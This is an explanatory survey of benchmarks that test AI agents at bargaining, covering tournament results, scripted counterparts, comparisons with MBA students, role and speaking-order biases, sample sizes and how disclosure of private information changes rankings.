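Self-play can show how a model handles each role, although it has no winner. In the Yale tournament, the seller always posted the first price, which could give it an advantage. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when two copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded, and 67.7% when two copies of o3 did. The rules were identical, so the size of the seller's advantage depended on how the model used the first offer. As a seller, o3 asked for 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other models asked for about twice theirs.

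In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers averaged 70% of the surplus when both sides used Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 50% for Google's models and 40% for OpenAI's. The higher share for Qwen buyers could reflect good buying or bad selling. Negotiations between different companies' models suggested bad selling, because Qwen's flagship kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagships, the smallest share of the three sellers.

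### The Yale tournament

On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported that Yale University was highlighting research on which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain. The notice doesn't name the models, but the description fits the tournament that Dirk Bergemann, Soheil Ghili and colleagues published in April. That tournament tested o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3-0324. All five date from 2025, so the ranking covers an earlier generation of models.

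Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The buyer's limit was above the seller's cost for 400 products and below it for the other 200, where the agents should have walked away. Each negotiation could last up to ten rounds.

The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in completed deals. It also gives a score that multiplies this share by the deal rate, so that failed negotiations count as zero. Both measures cover only the 400 cases in which a worthwhile deal was possible.

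| Model | Share as buyer | Score as buyer | Share as seller | Score as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

o3 bargained hard but still had the highest deal rates in both roles, 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. After its high opening price, it made large concessions to reach agreement. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up the most per round (67% of its remaining surplus) and had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate (86.4%). These are associations across only five models, which differ in many other ways. The instructions also advised every agent to open aggressively, so the results may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

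The opponent also affected whether agents respected their own limits. In the 200 cases where no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly one-fifth of those figures, so all of these losses must have come against o3. A tournament without o3 would have recorded no such losses for either seller.

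### A program as the counterpart

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tests agents against a program whose rules are fully known, so that a poor result can be traced to the agent itself. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the agent and the program negotiate the price of a single item. The program sets its own prices and decides whether to accept offers, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words.

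At the start of each episode, the program draws a hidden type with three parts: a reservation price, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The two sides then alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and neither may retreat from an earlier offer. After its opening, the program calculates each new price as follows:

- new price = last price − *λ* × (last price − reservation price) + a small random error

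Suppose the program is selling an item that cost it 60, and its last price was 120. If *λ* is 0.25, it lowers its price to about 105. Urgency and a conciliatory stance increase *λ*, and an aggressive stance reduces it. A large concession by the agent can also reduce *λ*, so an eager buyer may get less in return. The program never accepts an offer beyond its reservation price. It is more likely to accept other offers as they improve, as its own urgency increases and as the deadline approaches.

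Zhang and colleagues vary the setting across three regimes. In the first, the two reservation prices overlap, so a deal is worthwhile. In the second, the prices still overlap but the counterpart needs a deal more urgently, which tests whether the agent takes advantage. In the third, no price suits both sides, and the agent should leave.

They also vary the program's behaviour. Four of its six families combine two properties:

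| | Messages give clues about stance | Messages give few clues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden type mainly drives the prices | Candid | Taciturn |
| The agent's recent moves matter more | Expressive | Strategic |

A fifth family, Stochastic, has noisy prices and weak clues. A sixth, Adversarial, bargains hard and applies pressure in its messages. The agent is not told which family it faces. Each model plays 100 episodes for every combination of regime and family, or 1,800 in total, and all models face the same random draws.

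Because the program's rules are known, the researchers can calculate a reference policy, a way of playing that maximises the expected gain against the program. They use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final round. The optimality gap is the difference between the reference policy's earnings and the agent's.

The benchmark reports four aspects of performance separately:

- *Terminal value* is the agent's share of the available surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero.
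- *Agreement calibration* covers how often the agent closes a worthwhile deal and how often it agrees when it should leave.
- *Opponent modelling* is the error in the agent's stated beliefs about the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance.
- *Protocol compliance* covers invalid actions, prices outside the permitted range, and offers or deals that breach the agent's own limit.

### Why nearly every model closes nearly every deal

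These are the results for 13 language models and two simple programs in episodes where a worthwhile deal existed. The simple programs move a fixed percentage of the way to their own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Share of surplus | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Percentage of reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
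| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 64.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
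| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 22.2% |
| Fixed concession, 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Fixed concession, 1% | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 31.3% |

Every language model except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the worthwhile deals. This takes little skill, because the program keeps moving towards its limit and becomes more likely to accept as the deadline approaches, so an agent that keeps conceding will almost always reach a deal. The simple 30% rule, which doesn't use the messages, closed 99.9% of these deals.

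The price still varies a great deal. If the agent is buying the running example's item, which is worth 100 to it and costs the seller 60, a 69.9% share of the surplus corresponds to a price of about 72. Doubao's share of 52.3% corresponds to about 79, and the 30% rule's share to about 84.50. Deals at all three prices count equally towards the deal rate. When no worthwhile deal existed, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to one, and Qwen3.6 Plus agreed in 0.17% of those episodes.

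Modest differences in price can add up. In a version where an agent starts with $100 and buys from suppliers over 50 periods, GLM-5.1 finished with an average of $443 and Grok 4.20 with $110. But each played only four sessions, and Grok went bankrupt in one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Knowing the counterpart and exploiting the knowledge

Better information did not reliably produce better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterparts but ranked ninth by surplus. All 13 models gained less from families whose messages contained useful clues than from matching families whose messages did not. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a warm counterpart and reacting badly to pressure.

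*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations over several issues. Agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it accurately but often made concessions without getting anything valuable in return. Opening offers affected the final agreements more than each side's preferences did.

TERMS-Bench separates the reasons an agent loses surplus. It gives the agent the exact probabilities of the counterpart's possible types, calculated from the counterpart's behaviour so far, and then repeats the episode with the true type revealed. The gain from the probabilities measures the surplus lost to poor inference. The further gain from the true type measures the surplus lost to uncertainty that would remain even with ideal inference. Any remaining gap from the reference policy measures how badly the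 agent acts on what it knows.

For GPT-4o mini, 98% of the gap was of this last kind, and being given the exact probabilities slightly worsened its results. Claude Opus 4.7's gap came mainly from uncertainty. Once it knew the true type, it earned more than the reference policy, which Zhang and colleagues calculated with a simplified grid of possibilities. The reference is therefore not a strict upper limit on what an agent can earn.

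### Can a script replace a real opponent?

An agent could do well on TERMS-Bench by learning patterns in how its opponent program behaves. The code is public, so a developer could train an agent on millions of episodes and come close to the reference policy without improving how it negotiates with anyone else. The program is also designed to reward firmness and give less to agents that concede quickly. A person might get annoyed at the same firmness and leave, but the program cannot leave while the agent's offer is within the program's limit.

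Zhang and colleagues partly address this problem by using hidden types and six families, which make the program harder to predict than a single script. They also repeated the test for 11 models with prices and product descriptions based on 831 Amazon products, and the ranking was very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). This shows that the ranking does not depend on artificial prices. But the counterpart followed the same rules in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether those rules resemble a real buyer or seller. The researchers describe the reference policy as optimal only for their simulator, and they leave studies with people for future work.

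An experiment in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gives some reason for caution about relying on a single opponent. The Yale researchers trained Qwen3-8B by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 alone. When no worthwhile deal existed, the fully trained model made a loss-making sale in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1, the same as before training. Against o3-mini, which was not used in training, the rate rose from 4.0% to 6.5%. The larger Qwen3-14B did not show this problem.

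One remedy is to test the agent against several unrelated programs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) places nine open-weight language models in a small market with a fixed set of programmed negotiators, some as counterparts and others as rivals on the same side of the market. An agent could then do well by memorisation only if it learned the habits of several designs.

### Business-school cases and business students

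Testing an agent against people is the most direct way to find out whether it can bargain with them, and models are imperfect substitutes. *LLM Rationalis?* compares human negotiators with four language models. The people adjusted smoothly to the situation and to the other side, while the models tended to fix on the extremes of the possible price range, whatever their bargaining power. Comparing surplus alone can miss such differences. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models achieved comparable surplus with different trading strategies.

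Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, combine three kinds of pairing in one benchmark. Models negotiate with copies of themselves, with other models, and with students from an MBA negotiation course. They use five cases of the kind taught in such courses:

- *Main Street* is a negotiation over the price of a property.
- *Twisted Tree* is also about price alone.
- *SnyderMed* is a job offer with several terms.
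- *Top Talent* is another job offer, with seven terms such as salary, start date and location.
- *Z-lab* is a licence with two terms, in which some payments depend on regulatory approval.

Each side has private instructions and an outside option, and they exchange free-form messages for six rounds. A program converts the agreed terms into points. The researchers report the size of the joint surplus, which they call the "pie", and each side's share. They started with 326 models and kept 13 after checks, one of which tested whether a model would leave when no acceptable deal existed.

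*How PieArena ranks the models.* A win-or-lose ranking would treat a 51–49 split like a 90–10 split. Zhu and colleagues instead use the difference between the two shares. A 60–40 split is a difference of 0.2. They then fit this equation to all the cross-play results at once:

- expected difference = *g*(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>j</sub> + *γx* + *φ*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>i</sub> and *θ*<sub>j</sub> are the skills of the two models, *γx* is the effect of speaking first, and *φ*<sub>s</sub> is the advantage of one role over the other in case *s*. The function *g* is an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions within bounds, and actual results are normally distributed around those predictions. Suppose a recruiter's agent spoke first and won 60–40. If, ignoring the curve, the recruiter's role adds 0.15 and speaking first adds 0.05, these account for the whole difference of 0.2, leaving none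 to be explained by greater skill.

Fitting all games together produces confidence intervals and makes the order of the games irrelevant. Order matters in Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because each game updates the previous score. But the equation assumes that a role gives every model the same advantage. The Yale tournament suggests otherwise, since being the seller helped o3 far more than it helped DeepSeek-V3.

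GPT-5 was clearly the best model at Twisted Tree, the price-only case. Without additional software support, the leading models were too close to separate in the cases with several terms.

*How the students compared.* The human evidence comes from 167 sessions:

| Case | Who negotiated | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | Students with students | 23 | 87.4% of the maximum joint surplus |
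| Main Street | Students (sellers) with GPT-5 (buyer) | 89 | GPT-5 took 60.3% |
| Top Talent | Students with GPT-5, either role | 55 | Students took 53.8% |

On SnyderMed, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96.0% of the maximum, significantly more than the students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached 75.4%, both significantly less than the students.

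GPT-5's advantage on Main Street is harder to interpret because students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Being the buyer could account for some of the 60–40 split, and only swapping the roles could settle this. On Top Talent, the students' lead was not statistically significant, but the main analysis covers only 40 completed deals, which is too few to establish that the two sides were equally good. The students had also just received coaching on negotiations with several terms, and GPT-5 had additional software support. Both comparisons leave out failed negotiations, so neither share reflects the value lost when no deal is reached.

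Students played Main Street during their final lecture and completed Top Talent as an assignment in their own time, so only coursework was at stake. They had taken a semester of negotiation classes, which makes them a stronger comparison than most volunteers, but they were not professionals. *PieArena* reports that frontier agents match or exceed trained business students. The results support this for GPT-5 in these cases, but they are weak evidence about experienced negotiators.

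### Extra software helps some models much more

Zhu and colleagues also tested the models with scaffolding, software around a model that structures its work. One part tracks what each side seems to want, and another plans goals and tactics for the round. The table shows how the scaffolding changed the share of the maximum joint surplus that pairs of the same model reached on SnyderMed.

| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding | Gain, in points |
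|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 |

GPT-5 could have gained at most four points, so any improvement had to be small. But it also closed only a quarter of its gap to the maximum, while Claude Opus 4.5 closed half and Grok 3 almost three-quarters. With scaffolding, none of the models did significantly worse than the students.

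The same software made some models worse at arithmetic. In cases with several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of correct calculations fell from 80.0% to 56.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra tracking and planning overloaded models that already had long instructions to follow.

In cross-play on the same kind of case, scaffolding narrowed the gaps between models and changed their order. Grok 3 rose to third, behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A leaderboard of models without scaffolding may therefore be a poor guide for a company that plans to add it.

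### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single ranking assumes that if A does better than B, and B does better than C, then A does better than C. Bargaining need not work this way. Consider three hypothetical models:

- A opens with an extreme price and concedes only near the deadline.
- B is friendly and offers to meet halfway between the two opening prices.
- C ignores opening prices and waits, but gives in to a friendly counterpart.

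A beats B because meeting halfway gives a better deal to whoever made the more extreme opening offer. B beats C by being friendly. C beats A because A's extreme opening doesn't sway it, and it is still waiting when A starts to concede.

Suppose each negotiation has a surplus of 40, as in the running example before delivery was added. The winner of each pairing gets 28 and the loser gets 12, averaged over both roles. Two copies of the same model get 20 each.

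| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 20 | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| B's gain | 12 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| C's gain | 28 | 12 | 20 | 20 |

All three average 20, so a leaderboard would show a tie. The choice of model still matters, because someone who expects to deal with B would gain 28 by using A and only 12 by using C. PieArena's equation would also give the three models equal skill, because no set of single numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. It would count the consistent wins and losses as random variation.

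The example is deliberately extreme. In the Yale tournament, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and second in both roles, so a single ranking described the top of the table well. It worked less well lower down, since DeepSeek-V3 ranked third among the buyers and last among the sellers.

### How the pool changes the ranking

Suppose a benchmark instead tests A, B and C against five opponents, several of which are copies or close relatives of one model. The gains within each pairing stay the same.

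| Opponents in the pool | A's average | B's average | C's average | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 3 B, 1 C | 23.2 | 20.0 | 16.8 | A, B, C |
| 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | 20.0 | 16.8 | 23.2 | C, A, B |
| 1 A, 1 B, 3 C | 16.8 | 23.2 | 20.0 | B, C, A |

Depending on the pool of opponents, each model can finish first, second or last without any change in how it negotiates. Real pools often include several models from the same company. Four of the five models in the Yale tournament came from OpenAI or Google, and eight of PieArena's 13 came from OpenAI or xAI. If models from one company bargain alike, a company with many entries has more influence on every model's average.

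Scripted tests involve the same choice, because their designers decide how often each kind of counterpart appears. On TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GLM-5.1 by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Opus loses 6.3 points when counterparts give useful clues, so a different mix of counterparts could reverse the order.

An agent's prompt can matter as much as its model. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan describes the competition as a round-robin tournament with participants from more than 40 countries. An agent's ranking in such a contest depends on which prompts the other competitors submitted.

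Benchmark designers should therefore publish the result for every pairing and role alongside any average. Readers could then give more weight to the opponents they expect to meet, which may include weaker models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, some runs mixed agents based on Claude Opus with agents based on the less powerful Claude Haiku 4.5. Readers would also need to update those weights as the mix of agents changes. In a market where most agents are B, people do best by choosing A, but if many of them switch to A, the best choice becomes C.

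## How can a test avoid favouring one side by accident?

Publishing the results of every pairing shows who did well against whom, but a pairing can still favour one side. If one agent always sells, always makes the last offer before the deadline or has clearer instructions, its score reflects that advantage as well as its skill. Most of these advantages are simple to correct.

| Source of advantage | Remedy |
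|---|---|
| Role (buyer or seller) | Play every scenario twice, with the roles swapped |
| Who speaks first | Let each side open half the negotiations in each role |
| Who makes the last offer | Use both odd and even message limits |
| Opening price | Give every model the same asking prices, and vary them independently of the reservation prices |
| Outside options | Make them equal or swap them, and score each side's gain over its own option |
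| Prompt wording | Match the instructions for the two roles, and repeat the test with several paraphrases |
| Reasoning budget and tools | Give both sides the same settings, and report how much text each generated |
| Scenarios seen in training | Generate fresh scenarios or keep some secret |

### Swapping the roles

Suppose model A sells to model B and takes 65% of the surplus. A test that stopped there would put A 30 points ahead. When they swap roles, B takes 55% as the seller and leaves A with 45%. The averages are:

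- model A: (65% + 45%) / 2 = 55%
- model B: (35% + 55%) / 2 = 45%
- sellers: (65% + 55%) / 2 = 60%

Sellers averaged 60% once each model had sold once, so that figure reflects the seller's role rather than either model. Model A's lead over model B is 10 points, a third of its lead in the first result.

These two pairings can't show whether A is better in both roles, but adding self-play can. Suppose sellers take 70% when two copies of A trade and 50% when two copies of B trade. When B is the buyer, A takes 65% as the seller and B takes 50%, so A is 15 points better at selling. When A is the seller, A gets 30% as the buyer and B gets 35%, so A is 5 points worse at buying. B is the better choice for someone who only needs a buyer's agent, even though A has the higher average.

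Benchmarks differ in which role they favour. On TERMS-Bench, nearly every model took a larger share of the surplus in completed deals as seller than as buyer. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), buyers won 53.5% of 1,737 rounds, sellers won 41.0%, and the rest were draws. Designers therefore can't apply a standard correction for role and have to measure its effect in their own test. The equation in PieArena estimates a single advantage for each role, which assumes that the role helps every model equally. Having models swap roles avoids that assumption.

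The sellers on TERMS-Bench got larger shares but lost some deals as a result. GLM-5.1 closed every worthwhile deal as a buyer but only 90.2% as a seller. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether sellers got more because models are more willing to ask high than to bid low, or because the permitted price range gave sellers more room. Mirroring the numbers could help separate these explanations. Suppose prices can run from 0 to 200, the buyer's value is 100 and the seller's cost is 60. The seller can open 100 above the buyer's limit, but the buyer can open only 60 below the seller's. In the mirrored version, the value is 140 and the cost is 100, so the buyer has the extra room. If sellers still did better across both versions, the models' habits would be the more likely cause.

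### First offers, last offers and opening prices

Speaking order can matter more than any difference between models. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1 bargain over one item, with both sides knowing the seller's cost and the buyer's value. With a limit of two messages, one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. In completed deals, sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they named the price and 0.4% when the buyer did. Theory predicts nearly this result, since a responder with no turn left is better off accepting a tiny gain than getting nothing.

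With six messages, sellers took a 74.5% share when they opened and 32.6% when they answered. More messages did not help every model. For example, Grok 4.7's sellers still took 98.7% when they opened and 17.4% when they answered.

The last message in these games can only accept or reject an offer. With a limit of two, four or six messages, the side that makes the first offer therefore also makes the last, and its advantage could come from either. An odd limit, such as five messages, would separate the two effects by giving the last offer to the other side. GPT-5.1 often used its last offer to ask for more. With six messages and both figures known, it made an offer at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations between copies of itself, and in 13 of those it demanded a larger share than before.

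Speaking order had much less effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where agents had up to ten rounds. Each agent's instructions stated how much value both sides would lose with each round of delay. These announced levels of patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. Capability, the type of buyer and who proposed first together accounted for the other 10%. A designer who describes one side as less patient may therefore decide the result in advance. The Magentic Marketplace experiments found that the order in which offers arrive can also matter in larger markets.

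An opening price can also pull the final price towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The final price was generally higher when Oh and colleagues had sellers open at 550 instead of 520, and lowest when the buyer spoke first. Anchoring may be a legitimate tactic, so a test should distinguish an anchor the agent chose from one the designer supplied. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compared negotiations with no special instructions, with the seller told to anchor, and with the buyer also warned. It kept the seller's model fixed when comparing reasoning models with other models as buyers.

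### Unequal positions, instructions and tools

An agent with a good outside option should get a better deal, so researchers sometimes give one side a stronger position on purpose. They then need to swap the positions as well as the roles. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers had either a strong outside option and little time pressure, or a weak outside option and a lot of time pressure. Three of the four models settled at the same median price in both cases. Designers still can't assume that a stronger position won't affect the price, because a better model might use it.

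Wording can change the size of an advantage even when the rules and numbers stay the same. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), older models played a buying and selling game in several languages. GPT-4o's advantage as a seller was 19.1 to 20.0 points in English but 13.3 to 16.5 in Gujarati. GPT-3.5's advantage as a buyer fell by about six points. The same models stayed ahead in both roles, but in a closer contest, shifts of this size could have changed which model was ahead.

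Even when every model gets the same prompt, that prompt may suit some models better than others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a supply-chain study, uses matching prompts for buyers and sellers, and still describes its results as behaviour under those prompts. Testing several paraphrases of a prompt would show how much of a model's lead depends on the wording.

Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. Erdogan and colleagues requested low effort from every model, but each company defines "low" for itself, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning. Giving extra tools to only some entrants could also change the ranking, because tools can help some models more than others. The software that Zhu and colleagues added to their agents helped weaker models far more than GPT-5.

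### Cases the models may have read

A model can also have an advantage if the scenario was in its training data. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examines a benchmark adapted from HarborCo, a 1985 teaching case in which six parties negotiate over a building project. Teaching cases circulate with discussion notes and worked solutions, and some models may have been trained on them.

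Researchers could check whether familiarity with a case gives a model an advantage by writing a second version with different names, setting and numbers but the same structure. If one model does much worse on the new version than on the original while others do equally well on both, familiarity probably helped it. Researchers can also withhold the test scenarios. Entrants in the 2026 human–agent league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) receive examples but are warned that the evaluation may use different scenarios.

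Agents in the NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest had to cooperate with varied partners in varied situations without practice. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the agents fell well short of what reliable cooperation requires, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Good results on a familiar case may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will perform on an unfamiliar one.

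### How many negotiations are enough?

Two agents that negotiate the same case twice may reach different prices, so a small difference between averages may be luck. Suppose a researcher compares two arms, such as one buyer's agent with two different prompts, and the buyer's share of the surplus has a standard deviation of 0.20. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. Each arm then needs about:

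- *n* = 16 × (0.20 / 0.05)² = 16 × 16 = 256 negotiations

The first 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Without rounding, the answer is about 252.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of negotiations needed. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 64 negotiations per arm, while detecting one of 0.025 takes 1,024. In the role-swap example, A's share as a seller was 0.10 higher than B's, so 64 negotiations in each direction would be enough.

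*When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 16 conditions with 15 negotiations each, or 240 per model. If the standard deviation were 0.20, 240 negotiations per model could detect a difference of about 0.05 between two models, but the 15 in a single condition could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 or more.

Giving both arms the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because an easy or hard scenario affects both. If the two arms' results have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, about 128 matched scenarios are enough. TERMS-Bench gains this precision by giving every model the same random draws.

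Repeating a few scenarios many times provides less information than the number of negotiations suggests. Suppose each arm has 16 scenarios of its own, each run 16 times, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The 256 negotiations then provide about as much information as 256 / (1 + 15 × 0.3), or 47, independent ones.

Large leaderboards also produce false differences. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level.

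### GLEE: varying the game itself

A researcher who swaps the roles and runs enough negotiations may still learn about only one game. *GLEE: Games in Language-based Economic Environments* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with three families of two-player games with adjustable rules.

- In *bargaining*, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Each round of delay can make the money worth up to 20% less to a player.
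- In *negotiation*, Alice owns an item that Bob may buy. They take turns naming prices, and delay costs nothing.
- In *persuasion*, Alice learns whether an item is of high or low quality and sends Bob a message. Bob then decides whether to buy it at a fixed price. Alice gains from every sale, but Bob gains only if the item is good. They play 20 rounds.

The researchers varied three features of these games. The horizon in the first two families is either a known number of rounds or a large number that the players don't know. Players either know each other's private figures, such as the value of the item, or they don't. They can either write free text or send only structured messages. The researchers also varied the stakes, from $100 to $1 million, and the players' valuations or costs of delay. Combining the chosen values in every possible way gives 384 bargaining games, 576 negotiation games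 and 360 persuasion games, for a total of 1,320 configurations.

The dataset in the latest version covers 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, with about 80,100 games and 587,000 decisions. It also includes 3,405 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 195 of the configurations against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers excluded a further 1,247 people who failed attention checks.

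Because each of the 13 models can play either role, there are 169 possible pairings. Across 1,320 configurations, that makes over 223,000 combinations, about three times the number of games played. Shapira and colleagues therefore used linear regressions to predict each outcome from the rules, the stakes and the players' identities. The coefficients estimate how much changing one of these shifts the outcome when the rest stay the same.

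The table gives the estimated effects on efficiency in percentage points. Each range covers the different settings of the other rules.

| Family | What efficiency measures | Effect of free text | Effect of revealing private figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Value left after delay | +0.6 to +1.9 | −1.2 to −2.9 |
| Negotiation | Whether a sale happens when it should, and only then | −0.1 to −2.0 | +6.8 to +13.2 |
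| Persuasion | Share of high-quality items sold | −9.0 to −19.0 | −2.3 to +5.2 |

The effects of language and information differ in size and direction between families of games. Results from bargaining games alone would suggest that free text helps a little and that private figures should stay private. Results from negotiation games point to the opposite conclusion about private figures. In persuasion games, free text led buyers to purchase more low-quality items than a simple recommendation to buy or not did.

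Shapira and colleagues suggest that language helps when players need to coordinate but adds noise when there is a fact to establish, such as an item's quality. Free text made almost no difference in the negotiation games, so they offer little support for this. The paper also says that revealing private figures appears to harm bargaining only when players can send free text, but its own coefficients show that efficiency fell with and without text, and fell further without it. Longer games did not always help. When negotiators could not see each other's valuations, ten-round games were 3.7 points more efficient than open-ended ones.

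In the bargaining games, people's ranking depended on their role. As Alice, they gained 6.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash and finished ahead of every model, but as Bob they gained 17.1 points less than it and came last. Alice always makes the first offer, and people playing Bob seem to have been strongly anchored by it. The correlation between the first offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against a model.

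GLEE has weaknesses as a test of fairness between roles. The player called Alice is always the seller in negotiation games and always opens, so the data cannot separate the effect of selling from that of speaking first. GLEE uses one fixed prompt for each game because more versions would have left fewer games per configuration. Its main regressions also assume that a rule such as allowing free text has the same effect on every model.

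The models are now old, but researchers still use the framework. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) takes its payoff estimates from the public data. The *GLEE Competition*, the official competition of a workshop at the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, invited researchers to run their own agents live against other agents and people in August 2026.

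### What should each agent know?

Information can also give one side an accidental advantage, for example if a product description reveals the seller's cost. Extra information doesn't always help the side that receives it, though. When Cosentino and colleagues told only the seller about the buyer's preferences, the buyer's utility rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell slightly.

Erdogan and colleagues tested the effect of information by changing only what each agent's prompt revealed about the others. They kept the markets, models and rules the same.

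| Setting | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in several resources | Own values only | Which resources the other side prefers | The other side's exact values |
| Sale of one item | Own value or cost only | Whether a profitable price exists | Both exact figures |
| Double auction | Own value or cost only | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact figures |

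The main trading test had 90 markets with two resources. The single-item test had 15 pairs of values and costs, and each side opened once for each pair. The auction test had 30 markets, each with three buyers and three sellers. Copies of the same model filled all the roles. The ten models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7.

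The next table shows how moving from coarse to full disclosure affected five of them. The trade and auction figures are shares of the maximum joint surplus. The single-item figures come from games with six messages. They are Nash products with a maximum of 1, as in AgenticPay, and a game with no deal scores 0.

| Model | Trade | Single item | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% to 88.4% | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9% to 91.0% |
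| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% to 90.8% | 0.71 to 0.83 | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% to 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% to 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% to 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4% to 62.1% |

A ranking can reverse when the level of disclosure changes. In the auctions, Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 under coarse disclosure and almost 28 points behind under full disclosure. A benchmark that used only one level would mislead readers about which model is better suited to auctions.

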